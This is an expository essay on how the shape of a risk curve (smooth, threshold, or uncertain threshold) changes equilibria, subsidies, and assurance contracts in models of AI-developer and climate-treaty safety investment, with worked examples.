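# Threshold catastrophes versus gradual harms in models of safety investment

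## What a risk curve is and why its shape matters

Models of safety investment describe mathematically how companies or governments decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that would harm them all. Economists use them to study climate treaties and, increasingly, competition between AI developers. Suppose two developers are building powerful AI systems. Each would lose $1 billion in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it, and without any safety work the probability of a catastrophe is 20 percent. Spending a total of $300 million on safety would reduce that probability to zero, however they split it. How much should each developer spend?

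These figures do not settle the matter, because they leave out how the probability changes between zero and $300 million of spending. Suppose it falls in a straight line, by one percentage point for every $15 million spent. Each one-point reduction is worth $10 million (1 percent of $1 billion) to the developer that pays for it and another $10 million to its rival. Together they gain $20 million from spending $15 million, but the developer that pays ends up $5 million worse off, so neither spends anything.

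Now suppose that the probability stays at 20 percent until combined spending reaches $300 million, then drops to zero. The first $15 million does not reduce the risk. If the rival has already committed $150 million, a developer that adds another $150 million removes the whole 20 percent, which is worth $200 million to it, so it spends the money. If the rival has committed nothing, the developer would have to spend the full $300 million for the same $200 million benefit, so it spends nothing. Costs, stakes and end points are the same as before, but the new curve changes how much one more unit of spending reduces the risk at a given level of spending.

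### Smooth risk and threshold risk

A risk curve gives the probability of catastrophe for each level of safety effort. Effort may mean money, computing power, months of delay or cuts in emissions.

Under smooth risk, every small change in safety effort changes the probability of catastrophe a little. On a plot of probability against effort, the curve slopes down to the right, often steeply at first and more gently later. Under threshold risk, the curve jumps at a critical level of effort or capability. If the horizontal axis measures effort, more effort achieves little or nothing until the total reaches the critical level, where the probability drops suddenly. If the axis instead measures the capability of a technology, the technology is safe up to some level, beyond which the danger rises suddenly.

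The simplest smooth risk curve in the AI literature is a straight line. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and if that team wins the race, the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. Raising *s* by 0.1 always lowers that probability by ten percentage points. Other models include diminishing returns. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), a developer with safety level *s* avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). Raising *s* from 1 to 2 lifts that probability from 50 to 67 percent, but raising *s* from 2 to 3 lifts it only to 75 percent.

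Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses an exponential curve for the risk that AI causes human extinction:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, *Nx* is total spending by *N* people, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending equal to one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The first year's worth of GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and a second lowers it to 0.625 percent. The best amount to spend depends on the slope of this curve. Society should keep spending until the consumption it gives up with the last dollar is worth as much as the reduction in risk from that dollar. Jones finds that the best amount can be zero when the initial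 risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

The clearest examples of threshold risk come from outside AI. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, mentions debris in low Earth orbit. Once the debris exceeds a critical volume, one more collision can start a cascade of others that leaves orbital space unusable. Another example is a fish species with a minimum viable population, which goes extinct if fishing takes the stock below that minimum. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model an AI race with a safety threshold. Danger arises only when the most capable AI system exceeds the threshold, and it may start with a jump rather than rising gradually from zero.

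For AI, the shape of the risk curve is an assumption. Jones adopted an exponential form and tried a wide range of values in it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which links danger to capability, speed and safety knowledge, describes its numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk. Nobody can determine from data which kind of curve AI developers face, which is a good reason to check how much a model's recommendations depend on the curve its author chose.

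### Two meanings of "gradual"

Damage can grow bit by bit. Barrett calls this kind of climate damage "gradual", and each extra unit of emissions cut spares every country a little of it. He treats it separately from the large loss that every country suffers if total cuts fall short of a threshold. Damage can also come all at once, in one large catastrophe whose *probability* changes bit by bit.

In most models of AI races, the probability of a disaster changes gradually, and "smooth risk" always refers to that probability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful project is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and there is no outcome between a safe AI and a disastrous one. In Jensen and colleagues' model, too, safety spending changes the probability of a single disaster that harms every player.

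A delayed catastrophe is not a gradual harm in Barrett's sense, though the two can also be confused. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes some futures in which extinction immediately follows an AI takeover, and others in which it comes later, out of a risk that had been "quietly mounting in the background". Even in the later case, people lose nothing until the extinction happens.

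The distinction between gradual damage and a gradually rising risk of catastrophe matters little to a player who cares only about average outcomes. Cutting the probability of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point is worth the same $10 million as preventing $10 million of certain damage. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, note that in their model theory predicts no effort at all whether climate damage is gradual or comes as a catastrophe beyond a threshold whose position nobody knows. Uncertainty about the threshold makes the expected loss rise gradually rather than jump. In practice, people can observe damage as it accumulates, but a rise in probability from 5 to 6 percent may leave no trace.

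### Two meanings of "threshold"

"Threshold" also has two meanings, and confusing them can seriously mislead readers. A threshold in the risk curve is a point at which the danger itself changes. Papers also use the word for the value of a parameter at which the players' best choices change, as in "firms race if the prize exceeds X". "Cutoff" is the better word for that value, since the danger need not change when the parameter passes it.

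Barrett's climate model contains both a threshold and a cutoff. In a numerical example with 20 countries, catastrophe strikes if total emission cuts fall short of 600 units. This is a threshold in the risk curve, and it reflects how ice sheets respond to emissions. The countries can hold one another to the 600 units only if each would lose at least 420.5 units of value in a catastrophe. This minimum loss is a cutoff that exists only in the governments' calculations.

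Fudenberg and Koh use "safety threshold" for the level of capability above which danger begins, and "cutoff values" for the two levels of hazard that separate their outcomes. Below the lower cutoff, firms race, developing at full speed. Above the upper cutoff, racing by both firms is no longer stable, but pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety advances, is stable. Between the two cutoffs, either can happen. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same pattern in a simpler game where each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Only unsafe play is stable if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 0.515, and only safe play is stable if it is above about 0.921. Between those values, both are stable. Raising the maximum risk from 0.51 to 0.52 therefore adds little danger but makes a safe outcome possible.

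*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. Its "catastrophic threshold" is the amount of harm a catastrophe must cause for pausing to become a state's better choice. The term is easy to mistake for a sudden jump in the risk curve. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winning state raced and zero if it paused.

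### The games that players find themselves in

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care more about being together than about the coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend wants to go to the other shop alone. We can use the concept to identify which outcomes are stable once reached, but not to predict which one the friends will reach or whether they will like it.

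Safety is often a public good, something that benefits everyone no matter who paid for it. Barrett and Dannenberg studied a public good in a laboratory experiment with poker chips. A cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and pays €0.05 to each of the ten players in the group, including the buyer. Each chip returns €0.50 to the group but leaves its buyer €0.05 worse off, so a selfish player buys none, whatever the others do. If all ten players bought their full allowance of ten cheap chips, each would finish €4 ahead. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The two developers on the straight-line risk curve face the same dilemma.

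The dilemma arises from an externality, an effect of one player's choice on others that the player doesn't take into account. The €0.45 that a chip pays to the other nine players is a helpful externality. Speed in an AI race produces a harmful one, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe that starts at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory has at stake, but the laboratory that speeds up considers only its own stake.

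A coordination game has several equilibria, here a safe one and a dangerous one, and each player wants to match the others. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of climate change, supposing that catastrophe begins beyond 2°C of warming and that the world cannot stay below that threshold unless large emitters such as China and the United States cut emissions. A large emitter that is confident the others will cut has a reason to do the same, because its contribution then prevents the catastrophe, but it lacks that reason if it expects the others to fail. The two developers facing the $300 million threshold are in the same kind of game, with one equilibrium where each spends $150 million and another where neither spends anything.

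### Danger over time

In many models of AI safety investment, the players choose repeatedly, so a single probability of catastrophe is not enough. Modellers then use a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Effort or capability sets the hazard rate at each moment, and the total hazard over the whole period determines the overall probability of catastrophe.

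Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. Twelve months at 0.01 give a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. This correction is small at low rates and large at high ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a hazard of 0.0492 a month corresponds to a 4.8 percent probability of catastrophe within the month. In the same model, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month at the end of an unrestrained AI takeoff, which would mean a probability of about 70 percent within one month if the rate held steady. A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can therefore exceed 1. Some models attach the hazard to the time during which a dangerous capability exists (state risk), and others attach it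 to each advance to a new capability (step risk).

### From the curve to the policy

On the straight-line curve, the only equilibrium is the dangerous one, in which neither developer spends on safety. Even if they agreed that both should spend, each would still gain by spending nothing. A government that wants a different result has to change what they gain or lose. A subsidy of a little over $5 million on each $15 million of safety work would be enough, and so would a binding rule with a large enough fine.

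At the $300 million threshold, a safe equilibrium already exists, but each developer lacks confidence that the other will invest. An agreement can provide that confidence without a fine, because a developer that expects its rival to pay $150 million loses by backing out. Barrett makes this argument for climate treaties, provided countries know where the threshold is and the catastrophe is severe enough. A policymaker who treats a threshold risk as gradual pays for subsidies that a credible promise could have replaced. It is worse to treat a gradual risk as a threshold, because everyone then relies on a promise that nobody has a reason to keep. For any risk curve, a policymaker therefore needs to know which equilibria exist and which policy moves the players from the dangerous one to the safe one.

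## One safety game solved under four risk curves

The following invented game is small enough to solve by hand. Only the risk curve changes between its four versions, which isolates the curve's effect. Two developers each choose a level of safety effort between 0 and 1, at the same time and without consulting each other. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the developer's own loss, and a catastrophe adds 1.5 to each developer's loss, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe, p, depends on the developers' combined effort, X, which ranges from 0 to 2. Each developer wants to minimize its expected loss, which is its own effort plus 1.5 × p. On all four curves, a catastrophe is certain if neither developer invests, and impossible or very unlikely if both invest fully.

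Most of the answers come from the slope of the curve, which is the amount by which p falls per unit of extra effort. A unit of extra effort costs the developer that makes it 1 and saves it 1.5 times the slope, so it is worthwhile for that developer only where the slope is above 2/3. It saves the two developers together 3 times the slope, so it is worthwhile for the pair wherever the slope is above 1/3. Where the slope is between 1/3 and 2/3, both would benefit from more effort, but neither will provide it. This test applies only to small changes in effort, so at a sudden drop in p we have to compare whole plans instead.

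### A straight line

Let p = 1 − X/2. Each unit of effort always lowers the risk by 1/2, which saves the developer making it 0.75 and the pair 1.5. Since 0.75 is less than the unit it spends, neither developer invests, whatever it expects the other to do. Catastrophe is then certain and each loses 1.5, although each would lose only 1 if both invested fully. This is a prisoners' dilemma. If only one developer invests fully, the risk halves, but that developer loses 1.75 while its rival loses 0.75.

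Because the slope is constant, a developer has no reason to stop halfway. If each developer lost 2.1 in a catastrophe instead of 1.5, a unit of effort would return 1.05 to the developer who made it, and both would invest to the limit. Below a loss of 2 they invest nothing, so even a smooth risk curve can produce an abrupt change in behaviour.

### Diminishing returns

Now let p = e^(−2X), the exponential form that Jones uses for extinction risk. The slope of this curve is 2p, so the curve is steep while the risk is high and flattens as the risk falls. Each developer wants more effort until 2p drops to 2/3, which happens at p = 1/3 and X = 0.55. More effort benefits the pair until 2p drops to 1/3, at p = 1/6 and X = 0.90.

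Free riding doubles the risk here, but it raises the developers' combined loss much less than it does on the straight line. That loss is 3 if neither invests, 1.55 in equilibrium and 1.40 at the joint optimum. Acting selfishly, the developers still get about 90 percent of the reduction in loss that full cooperation would bring.

The test determines the total contribution but not how the developers split it. Each may contribute 0.275, or one may contribute the whole 0.55 and the other nothing, and in either case neither wants to change. If a safety-minded developer commits to 0.1 more than before, its rival's best reply is to contribute 0.1 less, so the risk stays at one third. The developer lowers the risk only if it commits to more than 0.55 by itself, because its rival then has nothing left to cut.

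*Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* analyses a related problem, in which each player can only take part or stay out and each additional participant adds less than the one before. It treats this as the discrete counterpart of models with continuous contributions. If our two developers could choose only 0 or 1, one would invest, cutting the risk from 100 to 14 percent. The other would not, because its unit would remove only another 12 percentage points.

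### A known threshold

Suppose instead that catastrophe is certain while X is below 2 and impossible once X reaches 2. As with the $300 million threshold, the game has two equilibria in which neither developer randomizes. In one, both invest fully, each paying 1 to avoid a loss of 1.5, and in the other, neither invests.

Which outcome the two developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a developer believes that its rival will invest fully with probability q and otherwise not at all, investing removes an expected loss of 1.5 × q at a cost of 1, so it is worthwhile only if q is at least 2/3. A developer that is 60 percent sure its rival will invest therefore does not invest, and neither does a rival that reasons the same way, even though both would prefer the safe outcome.

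If the threshold falls from 2 to 1, a single developer can prevent the catastrophe by investing 1 to avoid a loss of 1.5, and it will do so if it expects nothing from its rival. Zero effort by both is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Every way of dividing the required investment is an equilibrium, from an even split to one developer providing all of it, and each developer would like the other to invest. The danger is that both hold out. If they can choose only 0 or 1, there is also an equilibrium in which each invests with probability 1/3, leaving a 4/9 chance that neither does. At a threshold between 1 and 2, the developers need each other and still have to agree on shares.

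The table gives each developer's expected loss when the only choices are no effort and full effort.

| Who invests | Straight line | Known threshold of 2 | Known threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 1.5, B 1.5 | A 1.5, B 1.5 | A 1.5, B 1.5 |
| Only A | A 1.75, B 0.75 | A 2.5, B 1.5 | A 1, B 0 |
| Both | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |

Economists worked out the theory of such thresholds long before anyone applied it to AI. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied a public good that is provided only if enough people each make a fixed contribution. They showed that there is always an equilibrium in which exactly the efficient number of people contribute. In the developers' game, that number equals the threshold, whether it is 1 or 2. Palfrey and Rosenthal also found equilibria in which players contribute at random, like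 the one with the 4/9 chance of disaster, and showed that these disappear as the number of players grows large.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) derives two of the games in the table from a different choice. Two players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but inflicts an expected damage of r on both players. If the damage from two projects adds up and r is 3/4, the game is a prisoners' dilemma with the payoffs of the straight line. If two projects are no more dangerous than one and r is 3/2, the game has the payoffs of the known threshold of 2, because the danger disappears only when both players hold back. (Conitzer's payoffs are all higher by 1, since holding back means giving up a benefit instead of incurring a cost, but this doesn't affect anyone's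 choice.) Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between the two.

Conitzer also asks why anyone would end up in the dangerous equilibrium when the safe one is available and seems the natural default. He suggests that habit could be the reason. For example, two neighbours share a house that may be highly flammable, and both have always lit small, harmless candles. Then the shops start selling only large ones. Each neighbour still expects the other to light candles, and if the house is going to burn anyway, going without light achieves nothing. AI developers may likewise expect one another to press on because doing so used to be fairly safe.

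Expectations in such games can be fragile. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), groups of up to five people played a threshold game over five rounds. A full group had to give up 30 of its 50 tokens in each round or face an 80 percent chance of losing the rest. AI assistants that argued for cooperation raised the groups' success rate, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that argued for selfishness drew groups away from the safe equilibrium, and their effect was larger and lasted much longer.

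### A threshold in an unknown place

Developers may know that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. Suppose that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 − w and 2, where w is the width of the range. Catastrophe happens if the threshold turns out to be higher than X. Within the range, the probability of that is

p = (2 − X)/w

With w = 1, for example, the threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 2. A combined effort of 1.5 leaves a 50 percent chance of falling short, and another 0.1 of effort lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. Instead of dropping suddenly, risk now falls steadily at a rate of 1/w. Greater uncertainty spreads the same fall in risk over more effort, so each unit of effort reduces risk by less.

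By the test from the start of the example, the safe equilibrium, in which both developers invest fully, survives as long as 1/w is at least 2/3, or w is at most 1.5. At w = 1 the last bit of effort returns 1.5 per unit to the developer making it, at w = 1.5 it returns exactly 1, and at w = 1.75 it returns only 0.86, so each developer would rather leave the work to the other. Zero effort is an equilibrium at every width because a developer acting alone can at best halve the risk, which is worth 0.75 to it and costs 1.

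The safe equilibrium also becomes harder to reach before it disappears. Up to w = 1, a developer needs to be 2/3 sure that its rival will invest fully, the same as when the threshold is known. At w = 1.25 it needs to be 78 percent sure, and at w = 1.5 it has to be certain. Above w = 1, a lone investor can bring the total into the range where the risk falls, so each developer is more tempted to leave the effort to its rival.

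At w = 2 the threshold may lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and the formula becomes p = (2 − X)/2 = 1 − X/2. This is the straight line again, so the game is the same prisoners' dilemma. Catastrophe is still certain below the threshold and impossible above it, but players choose before they know where the threshold is, so they respond to the expected risk. An unknown physical threshold can therefore act like smooth risk. Values of w between 1 and 2 also fill the gap between Conitzer's two games. When only one developer invests, p is 1 at w = 1, as if two dangerous projects were no worse than one, and 1/2 at w = 2, as if their dangers added up.

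The same substitution works in other games, including a winner-takes-all race like that of Armstrong and colleagues. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived the dividing line for any number of identical countries, and then tested it in the laboratory. In their model the safe equilibrium survives if

w ≤ loss / (cost − direct benefit)

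The loss is what one country suffers in a catastrophe, and the cost is that of the most expensive unit of effort that safety requires. The direct benefit is what a unit of effort returns to the country that makes it, such as slightly milder weather, even if the effort has no effect on the catastrophe. The developers get no such benefit, so their dividing line is 1.5/1. The number of countries does not appear in the formula because each country compares its cost only with its own loss.

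A uniform range is a favourable case because its slope is constant up to X = 2, so developers willing to invest at all will continue until they are completely safe. If the threshold is instead most likely to lie near 1 and becomes steadily less likely towards 2, the slope is 2(2 − X), which falls to zero at X = 2. In the safer equilibrium, the developers stop at X = 1.67, where the slope is 2/3, and accept an 11 percent risk. Jointly, they would do best to continue to 1.83, where the risk is 3 percent. A narrower range of the same shape reduces the remaining risk without eliminating it. Nitzan and Romano's *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990) shows more generally that with some distributions, even the slightest uncertainty means players provide too little in every equilibrium, and that with enough uncertainty this happens under all distributions.

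More uncertainty can also increase effort. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) considers players who each decide whether to contribute a fixed amount. A contribution is pivotal if the group would fail without it and succeed with it. A player should contribute only if the probability of being pivotal is at least the cost of contributing divided by the value of success. For the developers this ratio is 1/1.5, or 2/3, the same value as in the slope test and in the confidence that each needs at a known threshold. McBride shows that when success is valuable enough, a wider range of possible thresholds can make a further contribution more likely to be pivotal and so raise total contributions.

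Both effects can occur in the developers' game. Suppose the threshold is known to be 1.5 and each developer contributes 0.75 in the safe equilibrium. Then let the threshold lie anywhere between 1 and 2, so that its average stays the same. If the loss is 1.5, each developer raises its effort to 1, because the last units are still worth more than they cost. If the loss is only 0.8, the known threshold would still support the safe equilibrium, since 0.75 is less than 0.8. With the uncertain threshold, however, effort drops to zero, because a unit of effort on the ramp returns 0.8 and costs 1.

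McBride's laboratory results fitted these predictions only moderately well. Subjects contributed more when their stated beliefs implied they were more likely to be pivotal, but they did not follow the 'cost divided by value' rule. The predicted direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the exact cutoff.

### What a subsidy does on each curve

Suppose a government pays 25 percent of the cost of safety effort, so a unit costs a developer 0.75. A developer now gains from extra effort wherever the slope is above 1/2.

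The straight line has a slope of exactly 1/2, so the subsidy brings both developers to the point of switching from no effort to full effort. With a 24 percent subsidy they invest nothing and catastrophe is certain, while with 26 percent they invest fully, which eliminates the risk and costs the public 0.52. A government that expects results in proportion to its spending would probably abandon the policy just before it worked.

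On the exponential curve, the subsidy has a moderate effect whatever its rate. Developers now add effort until 2p = 1/2, which lowers the risk from 1/3 to 1/4 and raises combined effort from 0.55 to 0.69. Reaching the jointly optimal risk of 1/6 would take a 50 percent subsidy, because each developer ignores the half of the benefit that goes to its rival.

At the known threshold of 2, the same subsidy may achieve nothing. A developer that expects its rival not to invest would still pay 0.75 for no reduction in risk, so the zero equilibrium remains under any subsidy short of the full cost. The subsidy does lower the confidence, q, that each developer needs in the other. Investing is now worthwhile if 1.5 × q is at least 0.75, so q must be at least 1/2 instead of 2/3. This matters if developers are about 60 percent sure of each other, but makes no difference if they are deeply suspicious or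 already confident.

If one developer can meet the threshold alone, the subsidy mainly helps when the developers haven't settled who pays. When each invests at random, the subsidy raises each developer's probability of investing from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers the chance that neither invests from 4/9 to 1/4. If they have already settled who pays, no risk remains, and the subsidy only shifts part of the cost to the government.

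Under threshold uncertainty, the subsidy moves the dividing line from 1.5 to 2. For widths between those values, it creates a safe equilibrium where none existed, but the dangerous equilibrium remains. Each developer still has to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival will choose safety before doing so itself. The subsidy has turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, so the government still has to help the developers coordinate on the safe equilibrium.

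### Paying only if the other pays

When developers lack confidence in each other, an assurance contract is a less demanding remedy. Each party promises to contribute only if enough others make the same promise. For the known threshold of 2, the contract would commit each developer to full effort if and only if both sign. A developer that signs alone owes no effort, so it is no worse off than if it had refused. If both sign, each loses 1 instead of 1.5.

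Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident may refuse to help because they fear too few others will come and the work will be wasted, which Tabarrok calls the assurance problem, or because they hope enough others will come anyway, which is free riding. If the mayor promises to start only when there are enough workers to finish, nobody's effort is wasted, but residents can still free ride. If the mayor starts only when everyone has agreed to help, nobody can free ride either, and everyone contributing becomes an equilibrium.

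Nobody signing also remains an equilibrium. Signing usually takes some effort or money, such as a walk to the town hall, so a resident who expects others not to sign won't sign either. In the developers' game, suppose that signing costs 0.05 in legal fees. Signing is then worthwhile if a developer is at least 10 percent sure that its rival will sign. That threshold is far below the 67 percent it needs without a contract, or the 50 percent it needs with the subsidy, but it is still above zero.

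Tabarrok's remedy is to pay the signatories a bonus if the contract fails. With a bonus of 0.1, a developer that signs alone comes out 0.05 ahead, and one that signs with its rival avoids the catastrophe. Signing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, which is why Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. Since both developers sign, whoever offered the bonus never has to pay it.

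Some experimental evidence supports such bonuses. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which a project needed several owners to sell their assets, and owners who held out could earn more. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus increased sales by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often as without it. Plain refunds may matter less. Palfrey and Rosenthal predicted that returning contributions after a failure would increase the expected number of contributors when players choose at random. But in *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. People may have worried less about refunds because every contribution in that game also earned its own return, even when the group missed the threshold.

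Refunds raise a practical difficulty when the threshold is unknown. In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, Barbieri and Malueg (2010) model contributors who are uncertain of the cost when they give and get their money back if the total does not cover it. This suits a building project, where the builder's final price shows whether the total is enough before anyone spends the money. Developers, however, may learn that their safety effort was insufficient only from the catastrophe itself, so a contract between them would have to depend on what each side does rather than on whether it proves to be enough.

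The curve also determines whether a contract needs enforcement. At the known threshold of 2 it needs none, for the same reason as at the $300 million threshold. On the straight line, the developers would be just as willing to sign, but once the rival has paid, a developer that breaks its promise saves 1 and adds only 0.75 to its own expected loss. The contract therefore works only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 0.25. At a threshold of 1, a developer may refuse to sign at all, hoping that its rival will pay for everything rather than accept the catastrophe.

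For the same reason, setting a good example works only on some curves. Suppose one developer moves first and its rival sees how much it invests. At the known threshold of 2, the rival follows and both are safe. On the straight line, the rival does nothing, and the leader loses 1.75 instead of 1.5. On the exponential curve, the rival reduces its own effort by as much as the leader adds. At a threshold of 1, the first developer does best to invest nothing, because its rival will then make the whole investment.

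AI companies have begun to make conditional offers of this kind. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, and the industry's proposals depended on mutual collaboration and some government regulation (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). His offer has the form of an assurance contract. If the danger resembles a known threshold that no developer can avoid alone, verification could be enough, because a developer that sees all the others pausing wants to pause too. If the risk falls in a straight line, a developer still gains by resuming work after verifying that its rivals have paused,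 so the freeze also needs penalties.

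## Climate treaties: the theory and the laboratory tests

Economists studying climate treaties worked out when averting a shared danger requires penalties and when promises are enough, then tested their answers in experiments with students playing for real money. The Kyoto Protocol called for emissions cuts without naming a dangerous level. In Barrett's view, it failed mainly because it could not enforce the cuts. The later Copenhagen and Cancun agreements also lack enforcement, but they name a threshold of 2°C of warming. Barrett asked whether fear of crossing such a threshold could persuade countries to cut emissions without penalties.

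### Cheap chips and costly chips

In Barrett's 2013 model, each further unit of emission cuts costs a country a little more than the last. For the laboratory, Barrett and Dannenberg simplified this to two technologies. Each of *N* identical countries can make some cuts cheaply, at a cost of cA per unit, and further cuts at a much higher cost of cB, which stands for something like removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every unit cut, by anyone, gives every country a benefit of b, because gradual climate change becomes milder. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also loses X. (In the developers' game X was combined effort. Here it is the loss.)

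In the experiment, ten players buy poker chips, which represent emissions cuts. Each player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought pays €0.05 to each player, and the loss X is €15. Players start with €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they cannot spend, so nobody can end up owing money.

Without a threshold, the cheap chips create the prisoners' dilemma described earlier. The costly chips lose money even for the group, which gets back 50 cents for each euro spent on them. A fully cooperative group would therefore buy 100 cheap chips and no costly ones, while selfish players would buy nothing.

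Now suppose that everyone loses €15 unless the group buys at least 150 chips. Only 100 cheap chips are available, so the group must also buy 50 costly ones. If nine players each buy ten cheap chips and five costly ones, the tenth does best to do the same. Its 15 chips would cost €6 and return €0.75 to it directly, so buying none would save it €5.25 but trigger the €15 loss. If the other nine buy nothing, the tenth cannot reach 150 with its 20 chips, and each chip costs more than it returns to the buyer, so it buys nothing either. This is a coordination game in which each player finishes with €32.50 in the safe equilibrium and €16 in the dangerous one.

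Finally, suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w. An unknown threshold acts as a slope, so each chip inside the range lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1/w, which is worth X/w to every player. A player buys a costly chip only if its own gain covers the price, which gives the dividing line introduced earlier:

X/w + b ≥ cB, or w ≤ X/(cB − b)

With the experiment's numbers, the safe equilibrium survives only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/(1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a costly chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than its €1 cost, and the equilibrium survives. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the chip is worth only €0.80 to its buyer, and the equilibrium disappears, although the chip is still worth €8 to the group. Even with a range of 100 to 200, each chip is worth €2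 to the group, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips and remove the risk.

The only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, even though a cheap chip costs €0.10 and is worth €0.20 to its buyer inside the 100–200 range. Buying all 100 cheap chips only brings the group to the bottom of that range, where the risk starts to fall. Going further requires costly chips, which no selfish player will buy, so the cheap chips aren't worth buying either.

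### What a treaty adds

Barrett models a treaty in three stages. First, countries decide whether to join. Then the members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and finally the outsiders do what is best for themselves. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Self-enforcing treaties achieve little against gradual harm. Without the catastrophe, each country in Barrett's 20-country example cuts one unit when acting alone, for a total of 20, although together they would do best to cut 400. A self-enforcing treaty attracts only three members, who cut three units each, raising the total to 26. With a known threshold and a large enough loss, the treaty attracts all 20 countries and they avoid the catastrophe.

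A country that stays out of a treaty can end up paying more than a member. Barrett shows this with a game in which six players have €40 each and must raise €120 together, or face a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they have left. If all six join a treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one refuses, the other five commit to €84 in total and leave the outsider to find the remaining €36. If the outsider pays, as Barrett assumes, it keeps €4. If it doesn't, it can expect to keep 10 percent of €40, which is also €4. Either way it is €16 worse off than inside the treaty, while the five members pay €16.80 each. This result depends on the members being able to commit first, which Barrett justifies by the customary rule that treaties bind the countries that have joined them.

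### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

Climate negotiators know neither how bad a catastrophe would be nor what would trigger it. The size of the loss is uncertain because melting of the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by between 2 and 7 metres, over 300 to more than 1,000 years, and people disagree about how to value damage so far in the future. The threshold is also uncertain. The geological record suggests that for the polar ice sheets it lies somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

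In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the loss changes nothing as long as the average stays the same. Suppose that missing the 150-chip threshold costs each player either €5 or €25, with equal probability. A group that stops at 149 chips still loses an average of €15 per player, and one more chip still prevents the loss. The average loss could fall to €5.25, about a third of its actual value, before the safe equilibrium disappeared. By contrast, if the threshold could lie anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, less than 7 percent either side of 150, that uncertainty is enough to eliminate the equilibrium.

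Barrett's 20-country example shows the same contrast. If the threshold is known to be 600 units, the safe equilibrium exists only if a catastrophe would cause each country a loss of at least 421. If the threshold lies between 590 and 610, each country has to cut 30.5 units to be safe, and its last unit costs 30.5. The dividing-line formula then gives a required loss of 590, which rises to 3,150 for a range of 550 to 650. The loss per country at which avoiding catastrophe is worthwhile for all the countries together only rises from 50 to 55 and then 78.

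Barrett's own table has much higher figures, 8,703 and 9,923, because his condition multiplies the required loss by the number of countries. That multiplication looks like a mistake. It doesn't appear when we use his stated payoffs to work out one country's best reply to the other 19, and it isn't in the 2014 model with Dannenberg. His conclusion about wide ranges still holds after the correction, but a very narrow range does much less damage than his table implies.

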